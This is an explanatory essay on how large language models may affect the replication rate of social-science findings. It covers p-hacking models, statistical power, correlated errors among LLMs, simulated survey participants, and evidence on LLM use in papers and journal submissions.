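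Fast p-hacking never reduces the exaggeration in published estimates and usually increases it. Slow p-hacking increases it when journals publish plenty of null results, but reduces it when they publish very few. In the puzzle study, for example, if writing about goals really adds one minute, only gaps of about 1.8 minutes or more reach significance, and these average 2.3 minutes. A psychologist who finds 1.5 minutes and p-hacks until the result is just significant will report about 1.8, which is closer to the truth than the average honest result that reaches significance. But if journals would otherwise have published the honest 1.5, the p-hacking increases the exaggeration.

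Cai and colleagues fitted the model to two literatures. They estimated that p-hacking had reduced the bias from selective publication by 54% in research on nudges (small changes to how choices are presented) and increased it by 27% in research on whether development aid raises economic growth. They describe both results as suggestive.

This result is compatible with Pollanen's because the two papers measure different things. Cai and colleagues study the average error in published estimates and say that their results don't cover false positives. In their basic model, a literature that reported only non-existent effects would have no bias, because its positive and negative errors would cancel out, even though none of its findings would be true.

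False positives matter more for the replication rate. Suppose researchers can push any p-value below 0.10 under the 0.05 line. This doubles the false positive rate, a, to 10%. In the example with 600 hypotheses, the replication rate falls from 69% to 58%, even after counting the extra true effects that get through. There is a small offsetting gain. A replication with 90% power to detect half the original estimate needs more students if that estimate is 1.8 minutes rather than 2.3, so its chance of detecting the real one-minute effect is about 95% instead of 80%.

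LLMs make slow p-hacking easier in almost all empirical research, but they make fast p-hacking easier mainly in research on existing data, where an agent can switch to another outcome, country or survey in minutes.

### Low power, and effects that are small but not zero

The example assumes 80% power, which is optimistic for many fields. In *Quantitative Political Science Research Is Greatly Underpowered*, Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2026) found that only about one test in ten reaches that level. Most of the political methodologists they surveyed greatly overestimated the power of research in their discipline. In the 2022 version of the paper, Arel-Bundock and colleagues estimated median power at about 10%, using more than 16,000 tests from about 2,000 articles.

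At 10% power the leverage of a test is only 2, meaning a true effect is only twice as likely as a null one to produce a significant result, so significance is weak evidence even when researchers run a single analysis. About 40% of tested hypotheses would have to be true to produce the 52% replication rate that SCORE found in political science. Going from one analysis to ten would then lower the expected replication rate only from 52.5% to 48%, because the search finds true effects almost as quickly as false ones. Easier search could therefore do more harm in fields with well-powered studies, while larger samples would help most where studies are weak.

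Van Zwet and colleagues modelled the strength of effects as a continuum instead of dividing hypotheses into true and false. They argued that few effects are exactly zero and that no study can tell a zero effect from a tiny one. They fitted the model to 16 collections of results covering about 180,000 studies. For SCORE's claims, they estimated that a significant result has a 99% chance of having the right direction but only a 73% chance of being significant again in an exact repeat of the study. For a result that only just reached significance, the chances are 96% and 41%. A field can therefore have a low replication rate even if nearly all its findings have the right direction.

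This is a good reason not to read a PPV of 53% as "47% of findings are wrong". But the estimate of 73% is much higher than the 49% of papers that replicated in SCORE. The two figures cover different sets of claims, which might explain part of the gap. The rest probably reflects factors the model omits, such as specification search and effects that vary between settings. Van Zwet and colleagues limit their optimism to research that nobody has good reason to distrust. For forecasting, the simpler formulas still work if "true" means "large enough for the replication to detect".

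### Which inputs LLMs could change

Starting from the 49% version of the example, with π = 1/6, w = 0.8 and m = 3, and changing one input at a time gives these replication rates:

| Change | Input | Replication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as much search | m rises from 3 to 9 | 29% |
| Half as many tested hypotheses are true | π falls from 1/6 to 1/12 | 32% |
| Coding errors disappear, having caused 5% of positive findings | a falls from 14% to 13% | 51% |
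| Larger original samples | w rises from 0.80 to 0.95 | 52% |
| Researchers report their first analysis, whatever it shows | m falls from 3 to 1 | 69% |

The sizes of these changes are invented, but the table shows where the uncertainty lies. Better code and somewhat larger samples each raise the replication rate by two or three points. Search and the choice of hypotheses change it by ten or twenty, and search could raise or lower it.

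Authors may search through more analyses because searching now takes almost no effort, while the reward for a significant result has stayed the same. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, point out that trying to refute a result now takes just as little effort. An author can have an agent look for analyses that undermine a finding, and a journal can demand to see them. But authors gain from searching and mostly lose from refuting themselves, so without pressure from journals, searching will probably grow faster than refutation. Researchers have also directly tested how AI analysts behave when someone wants a particular result.

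LLMs will probably lower π, because an agent can test every pair of variables in a survey, even if no one finds the link plausible. Editors might screen out the weakest results, but *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models how the visible features they use for screening could become less informative about quality as papers become easier to produce.

For the rate being forecast, only the overall share of true hypotheses matters, not how they are split between safe and speculative pools. Pollanen argues that mixing the two is worse than the average π implies. With a leverage of 16, a field where 10% of hypotheses are true has a PPV of 64%. If half its hypotheses come from a pool where 18% are true and half from a pool where 2% are, the PPVs of the two pools average only 51%. But that average weights the pools equally, while the safer pool produces almost three times as many significant results.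 A random sample of the literature contains the pools' papers in that proportion, so its PPV remains 64%. Agents could still lower the overall share of true hypotheses quickly, because they can test so many.

Making null results easier to write up would have the opposite effect. Briggs and colleagues cite research on a US programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists, where null results went unpublished largely because nobody wrote them up. An LLM can do much of that writing in an afternoon. Researchers who can publish a null result have less reason to keep searching, and raising q has the same effect in Pollanen's model.

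There is little sign of this yet. Briggs expects selection on significance to stay about the same as long as journals keep their current role. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that papers written with AI make fewer null statements.

Coding errors can hide real effects and create false ones, so fixing them should raise w and lower a. The gain is modest unless such errors produce many more positive findings than the 5% assumed in the table.

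Larger samples help most when studies have low statistical power, but LLMs reduce the cost of analysis much more than the cost of data, except when the data are made from text. Briggs and colleagues estimated that their LLM coded each article for about a thousandth of what a research assistant would cost, and it missed less. Even perfect power would raise the replication rate in the table only to 54%, because it would not reduce the number of false positives.

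The replication rate would rise far more if researchers used the savings to run a second study. If they repeated each positive finding once on new data, with 80% power and a preregistered analysis, and published only the findings that replicated, the rate would rise from 49% to 88%. Pollanen recommends making chains of studies like this the normal standard of evidence in fields where few hypotheses are true.

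In observational research, larger samples can make false positives more likely. Children who own more books may do better at school because their parents are richer. In a big enough dataset, the link between books and grades will be significant even if books have no effect, so a approaches 100% for the claim that books raise grades. A replication in another large survey would find the same link and count as a success.

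## Models and evidence of errors that many studies share

Most false positives in the models discussed so far arise by chance, and new data tend to expose them. Errors that many studies share can persist in new data, so it matters how similar LLMs make different researchers' mistakes.

### Why a million studies can be worth five

Suppose goal writing has no effect on persistence, and ten labs each run the puzzle experiment with 120 students. The labs will typically miss the true effect of zero by about 0.9 minutes, some too high and some too low. The average of all ten will typically miss by 0.3 minutes, and the average of a hundred labs by 0.1. Now suppose every lab uses the faulty timing script described earlier, and it adds half a minute to the goal writers' times. The average of a hundred labs will be close to half a minute, and adding more labs will tend to bring it closer to half a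 minute rather than to zero.

Errors can also be partly shared. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two studies of the same question, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they are identical. If the error of one study has variance σ², the error of the average of n studies has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding studies shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. With n independent studies the variance would be σ²/n, so n correlated studies are worth only

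effective number of studies = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and stops.

| Studies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

At ρ = 0.2, the first ten studies are worth 3.6 independent ones, and the other 999,990 add only 1.4. Kamitani and Shirakawa derive the same formula for a collection of successes from one generative model, and point out that readers who count the successes can't see this limit. The formula covers only correlated noise. A fixed bias, like the half minute in the timing script, adds to that noise and doesn't shrink as studies are added.

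### How alike are the mistakes of different LLMs?

The best evidence on ρ comes from tests where researchers know the right answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine LLMs judge the same roughly 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. That reduction applied even when all ten agreed, and switching to a different model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

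Ignoring the correlation makes evidence look much stronger than it is. In the same study, 79% of panels of 100 comparisons gave a significant result when the test treated every vote as independent, but 52% did when it counted each comparison once.

Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The vote scored this low even though at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

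Better models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. The evidence that models from different developers share confident errors is weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of such errors in GPT and Claude models, but the comparison was based on a dozen questions and wasn't statistically significant.

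These correlations are upper limits on the shared error that LLMs add, because some of the overlap comes from the questions themselves. Badly worded questions mislead people too, and human researchers already share textbooks, questionnaires and software. Measuring the extra shared error would require giving the same questions to groups of people. Answering test questions is also different from running a study, and other experiments have directly tested whether AI analysts choose the same methods.

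### What LLMs propose, and what they leave out

Studies can also resemble each other because their hypotheses come from the same source. In the largest test of this, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Honglin Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023. Most were in biology and medicine, and 9% were in social science. An LLM extracted the central puzzle, the background and the authors' hypotheses from each paper. Then 26 LLMs from eight providers, given only the puzzle and background, each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

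The authors rated five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The clearest difference between authors and models was in null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues counted a hypothesis as null only when it was an actual prediction of no effect, such as that changing people's social media feeds for six months won't change how they feel about the opposing party. Authors made such predictions in 0.8% of papers. Every model made them much less often, nearly all in fewer than 0.4% of cases. For 90.6% of the papers whose authors had predicted a null, no model did. Giving the models the paper's introduction or letting them search the web didn't close the gap.

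The models differed more in the variety of their ideas. Hypotheses from ordinary chat models clustered together, while those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as varied as the human authors' hypotheses. Yet in a check on 10,000 papers, no reasoning model proposed a null hypothesis more than 0.05% of the time. Since the leading models are now reasoning models, the shortage of null hypotheses will probably last longer than the lack of variety.

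When scientists rated an LLM's suggested hypotheses on a nine-point scale, each extra point for probability raised their willingness to pursue a hypothesis by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. If researchers filter an LLM's suggestions this way, the share of tested hypotheses that are true may fall less than it would if agents tested everything. But the scientists also preferred ideas close to their own work, so the filter may keep whole fields working on familiar ideas. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the suggestions, regardless of how they rated them. The suggestions scored lowest in the social sciences, the fields this forecast covers.

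LLMs were a poor substitute for these raters. None of the LLM judges' ratings correlated with the experts' above 0.35, and the judges gave almost everything a middling-to-good score. They also rated LLM hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 6.67 and 4.36). A smaller model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better. On novelty in biology, it picked the scientist's preferred hypothesis in 69% of pairs, whereas two human reviewers of the same conference paper agree about 61% of the time.

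Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 to see whether the literature as a whole was changing. The share of abstracts with no null statement was falling before ChatGPT came out, then rose in both fields. It rose faster in medicine, where research on or with AI is more common. The share averaged 74% in medicine and 77% in social science over the whole period.

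Polishing doesn't seem to be the cause, because when an LLM rewrote 100,000 abstracts from 2019, the share of null statements didn't change. But the analysis covers all papers and doesn't identify which authors used an LLM. Bao and colleagues suggest that LLMs may discourage null hypotheses at the start of a project, or may steer researchers towards questions with plenty of data, where high power makes null results rarer. The second would raise the replication rate. The first would have little direct effect on it, because authors predict nulls in so few papers and the forecast samples only significant results. The main loss would be studies that set out to show where a popular claim fails.

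### A model in which AI helps only up to a point

Bao and colleagues also built a simulation of a field that adopts AI. They call it a conceptual illustration rather than evidence, and chose its settings without measuring them. It works like this:

1. The field has 20,000 questions, each with a true effect. Most effects are small and a few are large.
2. Every study reports the true effect plus a bias common to all studies of that question, plus noise. Some of the noise is correlated across studies.
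3. The share of research done by AI runs from 0 to 1. As it rises, the number of studies per question goes from 3 to 30, the error correlation ρ from 0.01 to 0.20, and a blind spot common to the whole field from 0 to 0.10. The share of null results that nobody sees goes from 75% to 85%.
4. For each question, the squared error of the field's average estimate is bias² + ρ + (1 − ρ)/n, with the variance of one study's noise set to 1. *Net knowledge* is 1 minus the average squared error.

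Hiding null results adds to the bias, mostly for small effects. In the model, a null is any estimate below zero. If the true effect is zero, half of all estimates are nulls, and hiding 85% of them raises the visible average by 0.59 times the noise in one study. If the true effect is twice the noise, few estimates are nulls, and hiding the same share raises the average by only 0.05 times that noise.

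The first and last rows below come from the published settings. The middle row is based on the assumption that every setting changes linearly between its values in those two rows.

| AI share | Studies per question | Independent noise | Correlated noise | Bias² | Net knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.330 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.565 |
| 0.25 | about 10 | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.119 | 0.726 |
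| 1 | 30 | 0.027 | 0.200 | 0.212 | 0.561 |

Increasing automation from zero to a quarter removes 0.233 of independent noise and adds 0.072 of correlated noise and bias. Full automation adds another 0.235 of correlated noise and bias but removes only 0.070 more independent noise, because most of it has already gone. Net knowledge therefore peaks between no automation and full automation. The peak comes earlier in a mature field with many studies per question, because there is less independent noise to remove. If null results were not hidden, net knowledge at full automation would be 0.76.

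The peak follows from the model's assumptions. Full automation would be best if AI only added studies, and using no AI would be best if it only added bias and correlated errors. The exact numbers also depend on uncertain error correlations. The 0.01 assumed for human research looks low, given how much researchers already have in common, and lowering the correlation for full automation from 0.20 to 0.05 would raise its net knowledge from 0.56 to 0.71. The correlations found among LLM judges make 0.20 believable for studies that leave every decision to similar models, but not for studies where people still design the experiment and collect the data.

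### Agreement can rise while accuracy falls

A replication project measures agreement between an original study and a repeat, not net knowledge. Errors that both studies share increase that agreement.

Suppose an author and a checker each decide whether a dataset supports a claim, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the checker repeats 20% of the author's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12% of cases, so the checker repeats 12% / 20% = 60% of the author's errors.

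| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| They agree | 68% | 84% |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 6% | 14% |

The author and the checker agree 16 points more often, although neither has become more accurate. If both also got worse and were wrong 25% of the time, they would still agree in 81% of cases, compared with 68% for two people who are more accurate but work independently. An editor who judged the process by how often the checker confirmed the author would think it had improved.

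The same problem arises when one LLM writes an analysis and another reviews it. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that a reviewing model adds no evidence if it sees only the finished output and has the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. Their remedies include giving the reviewer reference answers or outside data, and using a different model family. The results on LLM judges suggest that using a different family helps less than hoped. Outside data will probably help more, since they can contradict both models.

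### Citations that pass for replications

LLMs could also make one result look like several. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes two ways. In "ghost evidence accumulation", several AI systems draw on the same one-sided literature, partly confirm the same false claim, and then cite one another as independent support. In "replication laundering", one system's claim reappears in another system's paper as prior evidence, and later readers count it as a confirmation. If ten papers all rest on one experiment, ρ is 1 and together they provide only as much evidence as one paper.

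Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out as people use it. The early literature is large and mostly positive, but a multi-lab replication in 2016 found little support for the idea. An AI system that retrieved only the early papers could propose a new intervention based on ego depletion and cite many real papers, without inventing any facts. An automated reviewer could then reward the proposal for being well supported.

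Chauhan says that replication laundering has only structural support, meaning that the conditions for it exist. Some evidence for those conditions comes from a test Chauhan cites, in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned the problems. Chauhan's estimate that an AI pipeline amplifies the literature's positive slant 2.18 times is the product of three rounded guesses (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) based on related research.

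False confirmations of this kind wouldn't raise the replication rate, because replication teams collect data instead of counting citations. They could lower it. If agents keep reviving failed ideas, fewer of the hypotheses researchers test will be true, and a chance positive result will be easier to publish when it seems to have support.

### When the participants are simulated

An LLM can also stand in for the people in a study. A researcher describes someone, say a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio with two children, asks the model to answer a questionnaire as that person, and repeats this for a thousand invented people. This takes minutes and may help researchers find confusing questions before a real survey.

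But the thousand answers all come from one model, so they are not independent evidence about people. If the model overestimates how much nurses trust hospitals, it will do so for every nurse it simulates. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors in the simulated answers have a correlation of just 0.05. The thousand respondents are then equivalent to about 20 independent people. A poll of 1,000 real people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and a poll of 20 has one of about 22, but standard software would report 3 for the simulated sample. The real correlation will depend on the model and the question. Researchers can find out how far off a model is only by asking real people some of the same questions.

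If a study uses a model to simulate its participants, a second team could simulate another thousand people with the same model and get nearly the same result. The finding would replicate by the usual criterion even though no real person had answered a question. The model may even have been trained on the original paper and be repeating its conclusion. The forecast is therefore meaningful only if the new data come from real people or records of what they did.

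### When new data break the chain

One could reply that replication on new data exposes shared mistakes. Jeannot (2026) makes a version of this argument in *The Industrialization of Research*, writing that when AI systems with the same underlying model replicate one another, the result is an echo, and that the ultimate check in science is contact with nature.

A replication that collects new data does avoid errors specific to the original data. If an LLM suggested forty analyses of the puzzle study and the author reported the one that worked, the lucky result won't carry over to 1,050 new students. The same goes for a result caused by a spreadsheet error that swapped a few participants between groups, or for a claim that rests on circular citations. Many of the errors that LLMs might introduce are of this sort, so replications of the affected studies would fail, as they should.

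An error that belongs to the method can survive any number of new participants. Replication teams usually try to stay close to the original study, which is how the error gets through:

- **The materials are the same.** A team that reuses the faulty timing script will find the half minute again. Writing new code helps only if the new code doesn't come from an LLM that makes the same mistake.
- **The measurement is the same.** Suppose an LLM scores essays for motivation and gives extra points whenever a writer mentions a goal. Goal writers will score higher in every sample.
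- **The confound is the same.** In the example of books and school grades, richer parents will buy more books in the next survey too.
- **The new answers come from an LLM.** If online participants paste the questions into a chatbot, a team can pay a thousand people and still collect the views of one model.

A larger sample makes these "successes" more likely, because it gives the replication more power to detect the false effect that the error produces. In the earlier example, where 60% of findings were true and replications had 90% power, the replication rate was 55%. Suppose LLMs reduce the true share to 50%, but a third of the false findings now contain an error that the replication repeats, and those findings replicate 90% of the time. The replication rate rises to 61% even though fewer findings are true.

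Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend checking for such errors by running the whole procedure in a case where the effect should be absent. The control has to keep everything that might produce a false result. For the puzzle data, giving one group instructions as long as the goal group's, but about something dull, would reveal the faulty script because the half minute would still be there. Shuffling the labels would not reveal it, because that breaks the link between long instructions and the goal group.

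The forecast's protocol requires independent teams and new data, but not new materials, new measures or a control of this kind. For every 5% of published findings that are false and contain an error the replication repeats, the measured replication rate will be about four percentage points higher than if those findings failed to replicate as often as ordinary false positives do. Nobody has measured the share of such findings, either in research that uses LLMs or in research that doesn't.

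## How much scientists use LLMs and how papers have changed

How much LLMs can change the replication rate depends on how many researchers use them and for what. Their use in writing is the easiest to measure because LLMs leave traces in prose. Their use in analysis matters more for replication but leaves far fewer traces.

### Counting papers by their vocabulary

LLMs overuse certain words, including distinctive ones such as "delves" and ordinary ones such as "these" and "potential". Any author might use them without an LLM, but if they suddenly become more common across hundreds of thousands of papers, the size of the increase indicates how many authors used one.

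*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applied this idea to 1.2 million open-access papers. For example, going by the trend from 2018 to 2022, 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would have contained the word "these" if LLMs didn't exist, but 50% did. The gap is 17 percentage points, so authors must have used an LLM on at least 17% of abstracts.

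The true share has to be higher, because some of the abstracts that went through an LLM would have contained "these" anyway. If β is the share of abstracts written with an LLM's help, the observed frequency q is a mixture:

q = (1 − β) × p(human) + β × p(LLM)

Here p(human) and p(LLM) are the shares of unassisted and assisted abstracts that contain the word. Solving for β gives

β = (q − p(human)) / (p(LLM) − p(human))

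Nobody can directly observe p(LLM), the share of LLM-assisted abstracts that contain "these". If all of them did, the share of abstracts that are LLM-assisted (β) would be 0.17/0.67, or 25%. If only 80% did, β would be 0.17/0.47, or 36%. The safe conclusion is that β is at least 25%.

To get a closer estimate, Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained at least one word from a longer list. With enough words on the list, almost every assisted text contains one, so p(LLM) is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the real figure. But almost every unassisted text contains one too, so a small error in the predicted share causes a larger error in β. If the trend predicts 95% and the observed figure is 98%, β is 60%, but if the prediction should have been 94%, β is 67%. They therefore discarded any list that gave a standard error above 2.5 points. In simulated papers where they knew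 the true share, their estimate was always within two points of it.

The simulation didn't test the weakest assumption, that human vocabulary would have stayed on its old trend. People who read a lot of LLM prose may start to write like it, which would inflate the estimate. Others avoid words known as signs of LLM use, which would lower it. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) reports that the trends in several of these words changed abruptly in the spring of 2024, just after researchers had publicised them.

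### From 13.5% to 89%

The best-known early estimate comes from Kobak and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that authors had used LLMs on at least 13.5% of the previous year's abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, put the figure for full papers at 89% by December 2025. Much of the difference comes from what the two studies counted:

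| What the estimate covers | Share with signs of LLM use |
|---|---|
| Abstracts in 2024, simple gap in word frequency | at least 13.5% |
| Abstracts in 2024, newer method | 31% |
| Full papers in 2024, newer method | 52% |
| Full papers in 2025, newer method | 77% |
| Full papers in December 2025, newer method | 89% |

About half of the rise from 13.5% to 89% therefore comes from using a better formula and searching the whole paper instead of the abstract, not from growing use. The two studies also drew on somewhat different collections of papers. Gray searched full texts in all disciplines but used a simple gap, and estimated that LLMs were involved in more than 10% of papers published in 2024.

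The 89% doesn't measure how much text LLMs write. An author who asked for help with two paragraphs of a typical paper in the sample, which has about 5,000 words, would count as a user. When Holzwarth and colleagues took a random 255-word passage from each paper, only 40% of the passages from December 2025 showed signs of an LLM. The figure was 68% for passages from Discussion sections and 32% for those from Methods sections.

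Use also varied by country. Across 2025, estimated use was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries (28% for the UK) and 72% for papers from elsewhere (85% for South Korea). This pattern suggests that scientists used LLMs a lot for translation and polishing.

The figures above are all for biomedicine. In economics, *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) estimates that between 25% and 50% of working papers contained AI writing in the summer of 2026. In management research, the journal *Organization Science* found signs of AI in the abstracts of most manuscripts it received in February 2026. Different tools produced these numbers, so they don't show that economists use AI less than biomedical researchers do.

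### Writing is a poor guide to analysis

An LLM can leave the same words in a paper whether it corrects the grammar or drafts the whole text, and it may leave none if it cleans the data and picks the regression. The editors of *Organization Science* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), for example, used AI to write the code behind the figures and tables in *More Versus Better* and to help outline the text. They then revised the prose heavily by hand. Their detection software gave the article an AI score of 8.8% and classified it as entirely human.

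Surveys can cover LLM uses that leave no trace in a paper, but the ones that Holzwarth and colleagues compiled for comparison were about writing. In 2023, roughly a fifth of researchers said they used LLMs to write or refine manuscripts. By mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley used them for help with writing, although the sample was only a few hundred people and included some from outside academia. These results broadly agree with the estimates from word counts, which makes those estimates more credible. Neither the surveys nor the word counts measure how many researchers use LLMs for data analysis.

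The share of papers with LLM-assisted text is neither a minimum nor a maximum for that figure. Some of the 89% will have had only their English corrected, while some of the other 11% may rest on code that an LLM wrote. Methods sections offer the closest evidence, and in December 2025, 54% of them showed signs of an LLM somewhere in the text. But an author can describe an LLM's analysis in their own words, or have an LLM describe an analysis they did themselves.

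How carefully researchers check the output also matters. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites a 2026 survey of scientists who said AI saved them time, in which 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The rest spent a quarter or less, or didn't check at all. That may be enough for a paragraph of English but may be too little for a script that decides which participants to exclude.

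### Researchers who adopt LLMs post more papers

The largest study of what happens after researchers start using LLMs is *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025). It covers three servers where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). The comparison works like this:

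1. Take abstracts written before ChatGPT, have an LLM rewrite them, and record how the choice of words differs.
2. Use those differences to flag later abstracts that an LLM probably helped to write.
3. Treat an author's first flagged paper as the moment of adoption.
4. Compare the author's monthly output before and after that moment with the output of similar authors who never had a flagged paper.

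The panel covered January 2022 to June 2024 and included about 505,000 researchers who had each posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021. After researchers adopted LLMs, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to authors who had not adopted them.

The gains were largest among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the server, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Much of the gain therefore probably came from faster writing in a second language. If so, it could be harmless for replication. Writing up finished studies doesn't make their findings less likely to be true, and it may add null results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. But if researchers spend the saved time on quick studies of long-shot hypotheses, the replication rate will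 fall. Preprint counts alone can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

The size of the increase is also uncertain, because an author can only be labelled an adopter in a month when they post something, and authors who post more have more chances to be flagged. Suppose the software wrongly flags 5% of unassisted abstracts. An author who posts two papers then has about a 10% chance of being wrongly labelled an adopter, and one who posts ten has about a 40% chance. People who became more productive because of a new grant or a larger team would therefore be more likely to be labelled adopters. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they can't tell which co-author used the LLM. They still found an increase when they changed the detection method and the threshold, although its size varied.

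They also looked at whether good writing still indicates good research. They scored each abstract's complexity from the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without an LLM, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for about 7,200 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

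Busy editors have probably always used the quality of the prose as a rough guide to how much care went into the work, but that guide is now misleading. However, the evidence for this uses publication as the measure of quality, and many published findings fail to replicate. Nobody has checked whether the findings in the LLM-assisted preprints replicate on new data.

After adopting LLMs, authors also cited slightly newer and less famous work, and more books. This is some evidence against the fear that LLMs will steer everyone towards the same few classics, though authors can cite a wider range of papers without testing a wider range of ideas.

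### Totals have grown unevenly

Submissions to the big publishers are rising, as we would expect if LLM adopters really produce 50% more papers. *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that submissions to Elsevier's journals rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and that Springer Nature's rose by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. arXiv grew more slowly, by 14%, from 248,823 papers in 2024 to 284,486 in 2025.

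In economics, growth in the number of papers accelerated modestly at first. *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, June 2026) compared growth rates before and after mid-2024. The number of new economics papers on arXiv grew by 14% a year before and 19% a year after. At the National Bureau of Economic Research, whose working papers come only from its affiliated economists, growth rose from 5% to 9%. Submissions to the *American Economic Review* were still below their 2018 peak. By September, Goldsmith-Pinkham saw substantial but uneven growth in working papers across outlets, and a less dramatic change in submissions.

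These totals don't contradict the study of adopters. Two years of growth at 19% instead of 14% produce about 9% more papers. That is what would happen if a quarter of authors adopted LLMs and each posted 36% more. But the totals do make it hard to argue that economics was already drowning in machine-made papers by the middle of 2026. Anyone who assumes that the number of tested hypotheses has tripled there, as in some of the gloomier versions of the publication model, has little support from these counts. (They might still be right about the number of analyses behind each paper, which no count of papers reveals.)

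Several journals have nonetheless begun to limit submissions. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) describes a machine-learning journal that introduced an annual quota after its submissions tripled in a year, with many people sending four to six papers within a week or two. A leading public administration journal will limit each author to three submissions a year from January 2027. *California Management Review* found its existing caps insufficient and began charging a fee in September 2026.

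Rationing submissions could help replication if authors choose more carefully what to submit. Someone with six drafts and two slots has a reason to submit the two they trust most, but also a reason to submit the two with the most striking results. Striking results from small studies are the most likely to shrink when the studies are repeated.

### What one journal received and what it published

A surge in weak submissions affects the replication rate only if those papers get published. *Organization Science* is the best place to look because its editors could see both what was submitted and what was published. Gartenberg and colleagues analysed all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, using the AI detector Pangram to give each abstract an AI score from 0% to 100%. To check for false positives, they used abstracts from the two years before ChatGPT, nearly all of which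 scored as human.

Submissions in 2024 and 2025 were 42% higher than in the two years before. Manuscripts with little or no AI writing became less common over the period, so manuscripts with more of it account for the whole increase. The journal treated them very differently:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
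| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use did no detectable harm, since the difference between the top two rows is well within chance. Manuscripts scoring above 30% made up 25% of submissions but only 11% of invitations to revise. For those above 70%, the shares were 10% and 3%. Almost all the articles the journal has published scored below 15%, although many recent submissions haven't had time to be published.

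Heavier AI use probably predicted rejection because people with weaker manuscripts, or less time to spend on them, rely more on AI, not because AI made the manuscripts worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same author, heavier AI use was no longer a statistically significant predictor of rejection. This matters for the forecast because these people would have written some weak papers without LLMs too, and LLMs may mainly let them write more.

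Pressure to publish seems to be one reason for the growth in AI-assisted submissions. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how much they published in a list of journals that includes *Organization Science*. The editors identified 48 schools whose output in those journals had jumped after the ranking appeared, and matched them with 48 that had similar earlier records but a smaller response. After ChatGPT came out, the schools that had responded more strongly to the ranking increased their submissions more than the others did, by about one extra paper per school every ten months. Essentially all of the extra papers had AI scores above 15%. The editors acknowledge that their measure of pressure is crude, but researchers under this kind of pressure also have the strongest reason to keep searching until they find a significant result.

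The journal's screening has held up so far, but even if it stays equally accurate, more weak papers will get through when more are submitted. Suppose a journal accepts 20% of good manuscripts and 4% of weak ones. If it receives 100 of each, it publishes 24 papers, four of them (17%) weak. If the number of weak manuscripts doubles, it publishes 28, eight of them (29%) weak. To keep the share at 17%, editors would have to halve the acceptance rate for weak manuscripts to 2%.

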